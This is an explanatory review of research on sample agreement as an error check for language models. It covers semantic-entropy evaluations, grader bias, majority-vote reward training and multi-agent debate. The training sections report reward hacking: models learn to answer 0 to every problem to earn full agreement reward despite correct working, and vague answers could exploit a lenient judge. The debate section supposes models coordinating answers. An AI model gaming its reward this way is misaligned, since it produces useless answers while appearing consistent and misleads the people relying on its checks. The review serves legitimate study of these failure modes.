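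Someone choosing a second model as a check most needs to know how often the answers both models agree on are wrong. Few of these studies report this, but Ding's counts allow a rough estimate for GPT-4.1 and the three Claude models on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer as each Claude model on 22 to 29 questions. It shared ten wrong answers with Haiku 4.5, ten with Sonnet 4.6 and six with Opus 4.7. So 34% to 45% of the agreed answers were wrong with Haiku or Sonnet as the second model, and 21% to 27% with Opus. On its own, GPT-4.1 was wrong about half the time. Agreement with Opus was therefore a considerably better sign that an answer was right than agreement among GPT-4.1's own samples, but there are too few questions to tell which Claude model makes the best check.

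## How well does agreement flag errors in free-text answers, and who graded the tests?

Reported AUROCs for semantic entropy on free-text answers range from almost 0.9 to barely better than guessing. Grouping answers incorrectly and repeated errors can both lower an AUROC, and the number alone doesn't show which one lowered it. Much of the range also comes from how researchers set up their tests, including how they decided which answers were right.

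### The 2024 result

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models on five sets of questions, covering trivia, Wikipedia passages, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic. They used 400 questions from each set and asked for one-sentence answers. Some of the questions come with passages, which they withheld because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The table gives averages over the 30 pairings of model and question set.

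| Warning score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy, which ignores meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.10 higher than plain entropy, which is good evidence that grouping answers by meaning helps. Its score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

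Farquhar and colleagues call these figures a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors, because the tests also count errors that a model repeats. That's fair to the method as they define it, but someone reading an answer wants to know whether it is wrong for any reason, and 0.79 is the relevant figure for that.

### Lower scores in later tests

Later tests mostly found lower scores. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared six warning scores on two small models. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) measured semantic entropy on three models, then retrained the models to try to improve it. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran the broadest comparison, with 17 datasets and 16 detectors. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) combined 31 signals in a classifier and tested semantic entropy alone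 for comparison.

| Test | Models | Questions | Grader | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Six, 7 to 70 billion parameters | Five sets | GPT-4 | 0.79 |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Three sets | GPT-4o-mini | 0.71–0.76 |
| Li, Dai and Li | Three, 7 to 8 billion | Three sets | Exact match, then an entailment model | 0.66–0.78 |
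| Li, Fang and colleagues | Four, 3 to 14 billion | Eight question-answering sets | GPT-4o-mini | 0.59–0.66 |
| Bera and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Seven sets, pooled | Embedding cosine above 0.85 | 0.595 |

Some version of Mistral-7B appears in four of the five tests, and its results run from about 0.8 down to 0.6. Something other than the use of newer models must therefore explain most of that drop.

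The choice of questions may explain some of the variation in scores. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.88 for Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, 0.74 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on medical ones. It averaged 0.66 for the same model in OpenHalDet, whose eight question sets include multiple-choice questions and TruthfulQA, which was written to elicit common misconceptions.

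Agreement also seems to flag errors less well when answers are longer. In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy scored 0.52 to 0.56 on summaries, and 0.51 to 0.62 on maths problems for which the models wrote out their reasoning. A judge that compares whole solutions may well put two in different groups because they reach the same number by different steps.

Farquhar and colleagues also used a different equivalence judge, GPT-3.5, while Li, Dai and Li used entailment models, as did Bera and colleagues. It is hard to say how much this matters, because no two of these tests differ only in the judge. OpenHalDet does show that semantic entropy missed some of the information in the samples. With the same five samples, the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B on question answering, against 0.63 for semantic entropy. This may be because SelfCheckGPT compares the samples with the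 answer shown to the user, whereas semantic entropy gives a question the same score whichever answer the user sees. Even perplexity, which needs only one answer and its word probabilities, beat semantic entropy on question answering for all four models.

Bera and colleagues' 0.595 needs the most careful interpretation, because they pooled seven datasets with very different error rates. Mistral got 27% of the yes-or-no questions wrong and 85% of the multi-step questions. A pooled AUROC compares pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and by the paper's published counts, about nine in ten of those pairs come from different datasets. A score based only on which dataset a question came from would get about 0.78.

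Their combined classifier scored 0.81. They rescaled the signals within each dataset, which should remove some, but perhaps not all, of the information about where a question came from. When they trained and tested the classifier on one dataset at a time, it averaged only 0.63. The advantage of combining signals is therefore probably much smaller than it appears in the pooled results. Pooling may also explain an odd result in *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), where semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. That test used models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters in three domains, and error rates differed between domains by a factor of 37.

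### Do post-trained models vary too little?

After a chat model has learned from a large body of text, its developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) argues that this post-training makes samples too alike for agreement to be informative. On 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions, all ten samples fell into one group. Semantic entropy is zero for every one of those questions, so its AUROC on them is necessarily 0.5.

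The best evidence that post-training is responsible comes from comparing two versions of Qwen3-14B. The base version gave a single group on 1.0% of questions and the post-trained version on 28.5%. But the other post-trained models Liu tested did so on only 0.5% to 5.5%, so the size of the effect depends on the model and on how its developers trained it.

The result also depends on how answers are judged to be the same. Liu's main measure is how many pairs of adjacent words two answers share, so it can count a rewording as a new answer. Some of the difference between the two Qwen versions may therefore be in wording. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare models before and after instruction tuning. It found that when uncertainty about the answer fell, variety of wording sometimes fell and sometimes rose, which makes variety of wording a poor guide to uncertainty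 about the answer.

With an embedding judge, the share of TruthfulQA questions whose answers all fall into one group rises from 40% to 79%. Liu takes this as a sign that the 40% figure understates the problem. The rise could equally come from false merges, because embeddings often place opposite statements close together. Two embedding models with the same cutoff of 0.85 gave 78% and 92%.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured variety in meaning rather than wording, using stories that models wrote from the opening "Once upon a time". The stories varied much less after post-training, and generally less still in larger models. That fits Liu's claim, but a story has no right answer, and a model that always writes the same kind of story might still vary its guess at a date it doesn't know.

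Post-training doesn't seem to make the method useless. All six models tested by Farquhar and colleagues had been post-trained, as had the Llama-3.1-8B in *The Illusion of Progress*, for which semantic entropy reached 0.83 on TriviaQA. TruthfulQA is close to a worst case because its questions tend to elicit errors that models repeat. But these are all small or mid-sized open models, and the tests don't show how much answers from the best models of late 2026 vary.

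Li, Dai and Li tried to restore variation among the sampled answers after noticing that LLaMA3-8B gave identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD. Those errors can't fully explain the actual AUROC of 0.71. Even if they were all ranked as less uncertain than every right answer, perfect ranking of the rest would give 0.88.

To fix this, they trained models on several differently worded versions of each right answer, then rewarded sets of varied answers over repetitive ones. This raised the average AUROC over nine combinations of model and dataset from 0.71 to 0.76. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.74, so about half of the gain did not depend on the added variety.

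### Are these methods only clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, object more basically that these methods cannot expose a consistent error because they use no facts from outside the model. The methods rely on clustering, which means sorting items by how alike they are, without labels that say what the right groups would be. Semantic entropy does this explicitly. Graph-based methods do it indirectly, by estimating from a table of similarities how many distinct meanings the samples contain. Chen and colleagues argue that even asking a model whether its answer is true amounts to checking whether the answer lies in a region that the model already treats as believable.

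They also found that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. They took the 10%, 20% and 30% of questions that each method rated most uncertain, using Qwen2.5-32B on a set of science questions, and measured the overlap with the Jaccard index. Here are their figures converted to the share of one method's flagged questions that the other also flagged:

| Pair of methods | Top 10% | Top 20% | Top 30% |
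|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and the graph method | 24% | 28% | 42% |
| Semantic entropy and asking the model | 15% | 27% | 37% |
| The graph method and asking the model | 37% | 48% | 58% |
| Expected by chance | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Semantic entropy and asking the model barely agree more than chance would predict on which questions to flag. This casts doubt on the idea that uncertainty is a property of the question that any decent method would find. Both methods could still be accurate, though. If 40% of the answers are wrong, each method could flag a different tenth of the questions and be right every time. To find out, we would need to know how many of the flagged answers were wrong.

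The third complaint is that scores change with the number of samples, the temperature, the prompt and the judge's cutoff. Someone deploying a check usually can't know the best settings beforehand, so a paper that reports only its best result is misleading. Chen and colleagues want researchers to report the average AUROC over a range of settings instead. That seems right as long as the range is sensible, but their example starts at a temperature of zero, where the samples are identical and any agreement score is bound to fail.

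Chen and colleagues discuss the objection that agreement can be useful without measuring truth. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a check flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It accepts 680 answers, of which 120 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 30% to 18%. This helps if someone can look into the 320 flagged answers. Chen and colleagues respond that the errors that get through are the stable, confident ones, which are the most dangerous. This is a good reason not to treat accepted answers as verified, but it doesn't make the flags worthless.

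Their proposals vary in quality. One is to measure how many errors a check catches when it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. A check that strict flags only the samples that disagree most, so we would learn little about confident errors. Measuring the error rate among unanimous answers would be more useful.

Another proposal, conformal prediction, uses questions with known answers to build a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. A score that rates wrong answers highly needs larger sets to reach that probability, so comparing set sizes tests the score against the truth. But with free text, the right answer may never appear among the samples, and then no set drawn from them can contain it.

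They also want every method to first pass tests in code and mathematics, where a program can check the result. For open text, they would split answers into single claims and check those against search engines and databases rather than against another model's opinion.

### When a model marks the answers

Computing an AUROC requires marking each answer right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 do this by judging whether the model's answer meant the same as the reference answer. The equivalence judge also decides whether two answers mean the same thing, so the grader can make the same mistakes.

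If the grader makes the same mistakes as the judge, the test hides them. A blog post by Farquhar and colleagues describes a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. Their judge treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although here they differ. If the grader does too, a mixture of the two answers gets an entropy of zero and is marked right, so the test records a success. Shared strictness also hides mistakes. If the judge treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, and the grader rejects one of them for not matching the reference, the test counts a needless warning as a caught error.

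Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove a general version of this. If the grader's errors have nothing to do with the warning score, they pull the AUROC towards 0.5 but favour no method. Suppose a share *p* of the answers marked wrong really are wrong, and a share *q* of those marked right really are right. For errors of this kind,

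measured AUROC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1)(true AUROC − 0.5)

With *p* at 0.80 and *q* at 0.95, a true AUROC of 0.79 is measured as 0.72. Careless grading alone could therefore explain some of the low figures in later tests.

If a grader's errors correlate with the score being tested, they can make a useless score look good. For example, if 30 of 50 long answers and 30 of 50 short answers are right, length is unrelated to correctness, and its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader then wrongly rejects half of the long right answers, 35 long answers and 20 short ones are marked wrong, and the AUROC for length rises to 0.65. That is about as high as the best question-answering result for semantic entropy in OpenHalDet.

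Santilli and colleagues document how answer length affects both warning scores and grades, using eight scores, seven graders, four models and four datasets. An answer's probability is the product of its word probabilities, each below 1, so long answers look more uncertain. ROUGE-L, a common grader based on shared words, also tends to give long answers low marks, because a short reference can't match most of their words. Answer length alone was a competitive warning score when the graders used shared words or embeddings, but it came last when the graders were language models.

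*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much changing the grader can change results. For Mistral-7B on questions from Google searches, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.85 with ROUGE as the grader to 0.58 with GPT-4o-mini. (This is a 31% drop from the starting value; the paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower figure.) Semantic entropy was the most stable score. Its average AUROC went from 0.75 to 0.76 for Llama and from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral.

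Language models are thus the better graders, but Santilli and colleagues warn against using one model both to grade and to calculate the score. Li, Dai and Li come close to this by using entailment models both to group their samples and to grade any answer that doesn't exactly match the reference. Trained detectors raise a related problem. In OpenHalDet, a classifier that uses a model's internal activity scored 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering, far above semantic entropy. But GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and test answers, so some of the classifier's lead may come from having learned how GPT-4o-mini grades.

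### Rankings that depend on the cutoff

Many graders produce a similarity score, and the researcher picks the cutoff above which an answer counts as right. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) varied only this cutoff for LLaMA2-13B's answers on CoQA. One agreement score, which measures how far an answer lies from the other samples, could rank first or last depending on the cutoff. The original study had set the cutoff by hand at 0.7.

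Graders that don't use a cutoff can also be inconsistent. Liu, Lin and colleagues give examples where language models give different verdicts on whether an answer is right, and where one model's verdict changes when it is asked again.

Their solution is to avoid grading by using multiple-choice questions. They treat each option as if the model had written it and test whether a confidence score ranks the right option above the wrong ones. The labels are then as accurate as the test's answer key. But the method can't directly evaluate semantic entropy, which has one value per question and so gives every option the same score. The wrong options are also mistakes that a test writer found plausible, rather than mistakes the model made.

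### What people graded themselves

Few of the figures above are based on human grading. Farquhar and colleagues hand-labelled 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and found 45 false. Semantic entropy detected these false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. For the 30 pairings behind the 0.79 figure, they compared a sample of the automatic marks with human judgement.

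Most of the other human marking tests the graders, not the warning scores. Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers, and the language-model graders agreed with them best. In *The Illusion of Progress*, three people marked each of 200 answers, a deliberately difficult sample that included many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE's "wrong" marks and 74% of GPT-4o-mini's, so even the better grader rejected a fair number of good answers.

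A crude rule can grade short answers well. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, counted an answer about capitals, countries or official languages as right if it contained the reference answer. They checked 750 cases by hand, and the rule was correct in over 95% of the English cases and over 88% of the others. It would still accept "It isn't Italian" where the reference is "Italian". In their tests, detectors that used a model's internal activity did better than those that compared samples.

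Liu's labels look weaker because they came from a language model whose chance-corrected agreement with TruthfulQA's reference answers was only 0.49. The finding that samples fall into one group doesn't depend on those labels, but the AUROCs for the full set of questions do. Specialists graded the small medical exam test described earlier, which gave 0.97.

Grading by hand doesn't require a huge number of answers. With 300 answers, half of them wrong, the 95% confidence interval around an AUROC of 0.75 is about ±0.06. That is narrow enough to tell 0.79 from 0.60, but probably not to rank two methods that differ by 0.02, as many in these comparisons do.

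## What happens when models are rewarded for agreeing or see each other's answers?

A language model rewarded for agreeing with itself can learn to give the same answer to every question, which makes it perfectly self-consistent even though its answers are useless.

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models that were not trained to agree. Their agreement was a by-product of what they had learned, so it carried some information about whether an answer was right. Once agreement is rewarded, training reinforces anything that increases it. A model can increase agreement by learning to solve the problem, but ignoring the problem also works and is often easier. Researchers call this kind of shortcut *reward hacking*.

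### How the majority-vote reward changes a model

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with a majority-vote reward. In each round, the model answered each of 16 problems 32 times, and the software scored the final answers by the majority-vote rule described earlier. The software then adjusted the model to make responses whose final answers matched the majority more likely and the others less likely. The adjusted model produced the responses, and therefore the votes, for the next round.

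He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this loop leads. If the model gives the majority answer with probability *p*, fully optimizing for one round's votes would change that probability to

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, e^(1/β), every round.

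In the earlier example, a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. If the factor is 2, the wrong answer's share rises to 67%, 80% and 89% over three rounds, while the right answer's share falls to 27%, 16% and 9%. A real training step moves the shares only part of the way, but in the same direction. If the right answer had started in the lead, its share would have grown in the same way.

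Training makes this error harder for an agreement check to catch. Before training, self-consistency was 0.5, low enough to trigger most warnings. After three rounds it is 0.89, and the answer is still wrong.

He and colleagues also trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a related reward based on confidence instead of votes. The model's main answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

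### Early gains, then collapse

Even so, the method works surprisingly well at first. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on three sets of maths problems and tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's accuracy. With two of the training sets, this matched the model's peak accuracy when trained on the true answers.

The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy peaked there after 400 to 600 rounds, at about three quarters of what training on true answers eventually achieved, then fell sharply as the reward jumped. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Accuracy also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training went through it more than twice.

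He et al. tested five rewards based on a model's own agreement or confidence, and tuned the training settings for each. Performance eventually declined with nearly every combination of reward and settings. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Majority voting was among the slower methods to fail.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on science questions. The model eventually gave 0 as its final answer to every problem, and because all its samples agreed, each one earned the full reward. It answered 0 to a question about preparing a sugar solution even though its working reached the correct value of 68.4 g, and to a question about the top speed of a wheel even though its working contained the correct formula.

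Other papers describe the same problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) had already pointed out that answering 0 to every maths problem would win a majority vote whatever the correct answers were. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model trained by majority vote that correctly adds 109 and 33 to get 142, then gives its answer as 0.

In these examples, the model still seems able to solve the problem, but it has learned to give the final answer that earns the reward regardless of the working. A check that compares only final answers would find perfect agreement and miss flaws in the working that a person reading it would notice at once.

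A model's performance under this reward depends heavily on what it already knows. In Rahman and colleagues' main comparison, only a model specialized in maths made lasting gains. A small Llama model that had failed improved after the researchers trained it on 43,500 maths problems with worked reasoning. Training it on the same problems with only the final solutions didn't help.

### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

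Training a model by majority vote sometimes corrects its answers to problems on which the majority was wrong, which suggests that the training does more than strengthen the model's existing answer to each problem. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way for 20 steps and tested it on hard problems it hadn't seen. Its majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems before training, and became right on 13 of them afterward. Drawing new samples without training would have corrected only about a third as many.

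They explain that a training step adds up the adjustments from hundreds of problems and applies the total to the whole model. When they measured this, a problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label on one problem therefore does little harm by itself. The harm depends on whether the wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

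Suppose 64 problems in a batch have wrong labels, and each pushes the model by one unit. The pushes add up to 64 units if they all point the same way, but only to about √64, or 8 units, if their directions are unrelated, because they largely cancel. The right labels share a direction, so in a large enough batch they outweigh unrelated errors.

Wilson and colleagues measured this on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After they corrected for sampling noise, the update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers (a cosine of 1, within the margin of error). When they then flipped about 20% of the true labels at random, the cosine stayed at 1, but it fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share by a rule based on response length. With 31% flipped by that rule, the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

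This result is compatible with the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Giving 0 as the answer to every problem is an error that all problems share, so it would not cancel out. The newer runs by Wilson and colleagues may also have stopped before the decline. They used 256 problems per step for 20 steps, or about 5,100 problems. Shafayat and colleagues used 16 per step, and their model peaked after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems.

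Even the short runs showed signs of trouble. Errors from successive steps built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. On 500 test problems, training on true answers raised the accuracy of a 64-sample majority from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for training on votes. Only one model went through full training. Wilson and colleagues expect the method to fail where errors are shared, as with common misconceptions, or where training keeps returning to the same problems.

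The difficulty of the problems matters too. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on each test's problems, once with majority votes as labels and once with the true answers. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the gain from votes as a share of the gain from true answers.

| Test | Accuracy before training | After training on votes | After training on true answers | Share of the gain |
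|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59% | 80% | 91% | 67% |
| AMC | 33% | 52% | 83% | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | 8% | 22% | 63% | 26% |

Training on majority votes helped less on harder tests. That makes sense, because when a model solves 8% of the problems, the majority answer will seldom be right. The comparison with training on true answers favours the true answers, however, because the model was tested on the same problems whose answers it had trained on. On AIME, agreement rose much faster when the model was trained on votes than on true answers, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its maximum.

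### Ways to delay the collapse

The simplest precaution is to stop training before accuracy falls. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, accuracy peaked at nearly the same point on every test, so about 170 problems with known answers were enough to find a good stopping point. Training then requires some true answers, but 170 is small compared with 17,400.

When the model was trained on only the easiest third of the problems, selected by how often the samples agreed, it kept improving through three passes without collapsing.

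Very small training sets seem safe for a different reason. When Shafayat and colleagues trained and tested a model on the same 30 problems from AIME 2024, its accuracy didn't collapse. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer to each problem, so all samples earned the same reward and the model had nothing left to learn from. But agreement can no longer help check the model's answers to those problems, because nearly all of them, right or wrong, now have full agreement.

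Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried to make the reward harder to exploit. Their first method has a larger model rephrase every question. The majority answer to the original then serves as the label for the rephrased version, and vice versa. The method stayed stable on a set of 7,500 problems but collapsed on about 14,100 problems from DAPO. Rephrasing can expose a model that reacts to the wording of a question, but not one that answers 0 to everything, because that model gives the same answer to both versions.

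The second method takes the votes from a "teacher", a copy of the model that changes much more slowly than the model in training. A new shortcut earns no reward until the teacher has learned it too. The method was stable on both sets. With Qwen3-4B-Base trained on the DAPO problems, accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school maths test, was 64% with ordinary majority voting, 76% with rephrasing and 92% with the slow teacher. Training on true answers gave 85%. On the harder AMC problems, training on true answers still gave the best accuracy, 53% compared with 48% for the teacher.

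It is less clear whether the teacher should change at all. Shafayat and colleagues took all their labels from the original model before training began, and found this more stable than updating the labels during training, and about as accurate. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but gave much less of the useful update. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' tests, freezing the teacher generally lowered accuracy. A slowly changing teacher looks like a reasonable compromise, at least for maths.

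Another option is to reward the working as well as the answer. After each step, Zhang, Yao and colleagues estimate which of the sampled final answers the model is most likely to give. A sample gets a higher reward if its steps point to its own final answer early and keep doing so. This should penalize working that leads to 68.4 g but ends in 0, as long as another sample answers 68.4 g. Once every sample answers 0, there is no rival answer to compare with, so the method can't detect a complete collapse and has to prevent it. To keep answers varied, the researchers add a bonus for exploring less likely steps.

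### Paying for agreement without paying for a constant answer

Economists and computer scientists studied a similar problem before large language models existed. Suppose a company pays people to label images and can't check the labels. It could pay two people whenever their labels match, but they would earn the most by both giving every image the same label without looking at it. *Peer prediction* is the study of payment rules that avoid rewarding this.

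Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a solution for yes-or-no questions in 2013. Their payment rewards agreement on the same question and subtracts agreement between answers to unrelated questions. In a simplified version with two questions, the payment for the first question is

The score for a question goes up by 1 if both people give it the same answer, and down by 1 if the first person's answer to it matches the second person's answer to the other question.

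Suppose the questions are "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?"

| What the two people do | Their answers | Same question | Different questions | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the capital | Yes, no | 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 |
| Both always answer yes | Yes, yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both believe it is Sydney | No, yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Giving the same answer to every question gets no reward, because the answers match as often across different questions as on the same one. This resembles the chance correction in Cohen's kappa.

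The correction also works when people make mistakes. Suppose two people are each right 80% of the time, their errors are independent, and half of the true answers are yes. They agree on 68% of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). If they were paid 1 for each agreement, they would average 0.68 per question for honest work and 1 if both always answered yes. With the subtraction, they earn 0.68 − 0.50, or 0.18, for honest work and 0 if both always answer yes. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that, under their assumptions, no other equilibrium pays better than honest effort.

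The same subtraction should remove the reward for answering 0 to every maths problem. A model that always answers 0 would lose all the reward it gains, while a model that solves the problems would lose little, because different problems seldom have the same answer. None of the training methods described above subtracts agreement in this way, so their results do not test this argument.

Even with the correction, two people with the same misconception get the same reward as two who know the answer, as the last row of the table shows. The theory also assumes that people make mistakes independently, but samples from one model share the errors it has learned. Adding this correction to a majority-vote reward might keep the model from giving the same answer to every question, but the reward would still strengthen the model's consistent errors.

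*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It proves that honest and informative answers are the best strategy if all the models involved have the same prior beliefs, but calls this assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. Its rewards are meant to penalize both deceptive answers and answers that leave out information, which rewarding agreement alone does not do.

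### When a model decides what counts as agreement

With free text, an equivalence judge decides which samples earn the reward, so its false merges become something the model can learn to exploit.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, trained models this way on 18,000 questions from subjects such as physics and economics. Their method, EMPO, draws 12 samples per question and sorts them into groups by answer. To do this, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looks only at the final answers, not the working, and decides whether they imply each other. Each sample's reward is the fraction of the 12 samples that are in its group. If the groups contain seven, three and two samples, the rewards are 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17.

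EMPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 32.1% to 50.1%. Training on true answers raised it to 54.5%. Much of the gain may come from learning how to respond to the questions, because the untrained model reached 46.8% when shown five worked examples. On the harder GPQA test, the model scored 15.9% before training, 23.5% with examples and 28.8% with EMPO.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues recognize that a model could earn the reward by becoming confident in a common wrong answer, so they leave out questions on which the sampled answers already agree too much or vary too widely. This limits the pressure to agree when answers are already nearly unanimous, but it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes about which answers are the same.

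Vague answers are a particular concern. Suppose 12 sampled answers to the earlier question about how far ahead a traveller must cancel a train ticket include five of "a day ahead", four of "an hour ahead" and three of "in good time". An error-free judge that groups answers only when each implies the other forms three groups, and the vague answer gets the lowest reward, 0.25.

Now suppose the judge accepts implication in one direction, so that "in good time" matches both of the others. If the software groups the samples as described earlier, always comparing with a group's first answer, "in good time" ends up in the larger group or in the only one. Averaged over all the orders in which the samples could arrive, the rewards are:

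| Answer | Samples | Reward with a correct two-way judge | Average reward with a one-way judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day ahead | 5 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| An hour ahead | 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| In good time | 3 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The least common and least useful answer now gets the highest reward, so training would make it more common. EMPO uses a two-way judge, which should prevent this when the judge is right. But if the judge is wrong about certain kinds of answer, training can make those answers more common, and a false-merge rate measured before training could then be much too low.

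This is a prediction based on how the reward works. EMPO's main results come from multiple-choice and maths tests, which can't show whether free-text answers became vaguer. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also used tests with fixed answers when they compared their own method with EMPO. A direct test would have people count how many free-text answers are specific enough to be wrong, before and after training. It would also remeasure the judge's false-merge rate on the new answers.

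Like the agreement checks, the reward contains no information from outside the models. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of such training methods, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence. For long training runs, He and colleagues consider external checks, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof, more promising. These checks don't get weaker as the model changes, but they are seldom available for ordinary prose.

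### When models see each other's answers

Agreement can also lose its value without any training. In a *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. The final answers usually agree more than the first ones, but some of that agreement comes from models copying each other.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied debates between models of different abilities. Accuracy sometimes fell as the debate went on, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. Models often switched from a right answer to a wrong one after reading the others' reasoning, and they tended to agree with flawed reasoning instead of challenging it.

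*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the effect of discussion from the effect of voting. Across seven benchmarks, a simple majority vote accounted for most of the improvement that people usually credit to debate. The paper also proves that, in its mathematical model of debate, discussion alone doesn't change the expected chance that an answer is right. Debate can still help if something pushes the models towards corrections.

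Answers from a debate aren't independent samples, so agreement among them can be weaker evidence. If three models each have an independent 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, all three agree 37% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 93% of the time (0.343/0.37). If the second and third models instead see the first one's answer and always copy it, all three agree every time but are right only 70% of the time, so three matching answers carry no more information than one.

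Real models don't copy every answer, so the loss is usually smaller. A discussion can also add information, for example if one model points out a calculation error that the others can verify. But the number of matching answers doesn't show whether the models checked the reasoning or just followed the majority. If models deliberately coordinated their answers, even unanimous agreement would be no evidence that they were right.

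Anyone using agreement as a check should therefore collect each model's first answer before it sees the others, and calculate agreement from those first answers. If the models then discuss the question, recording which answers changed and why is useful. A switch after someone found a specific error is better evidence than one after a model saw that most others disagreed.
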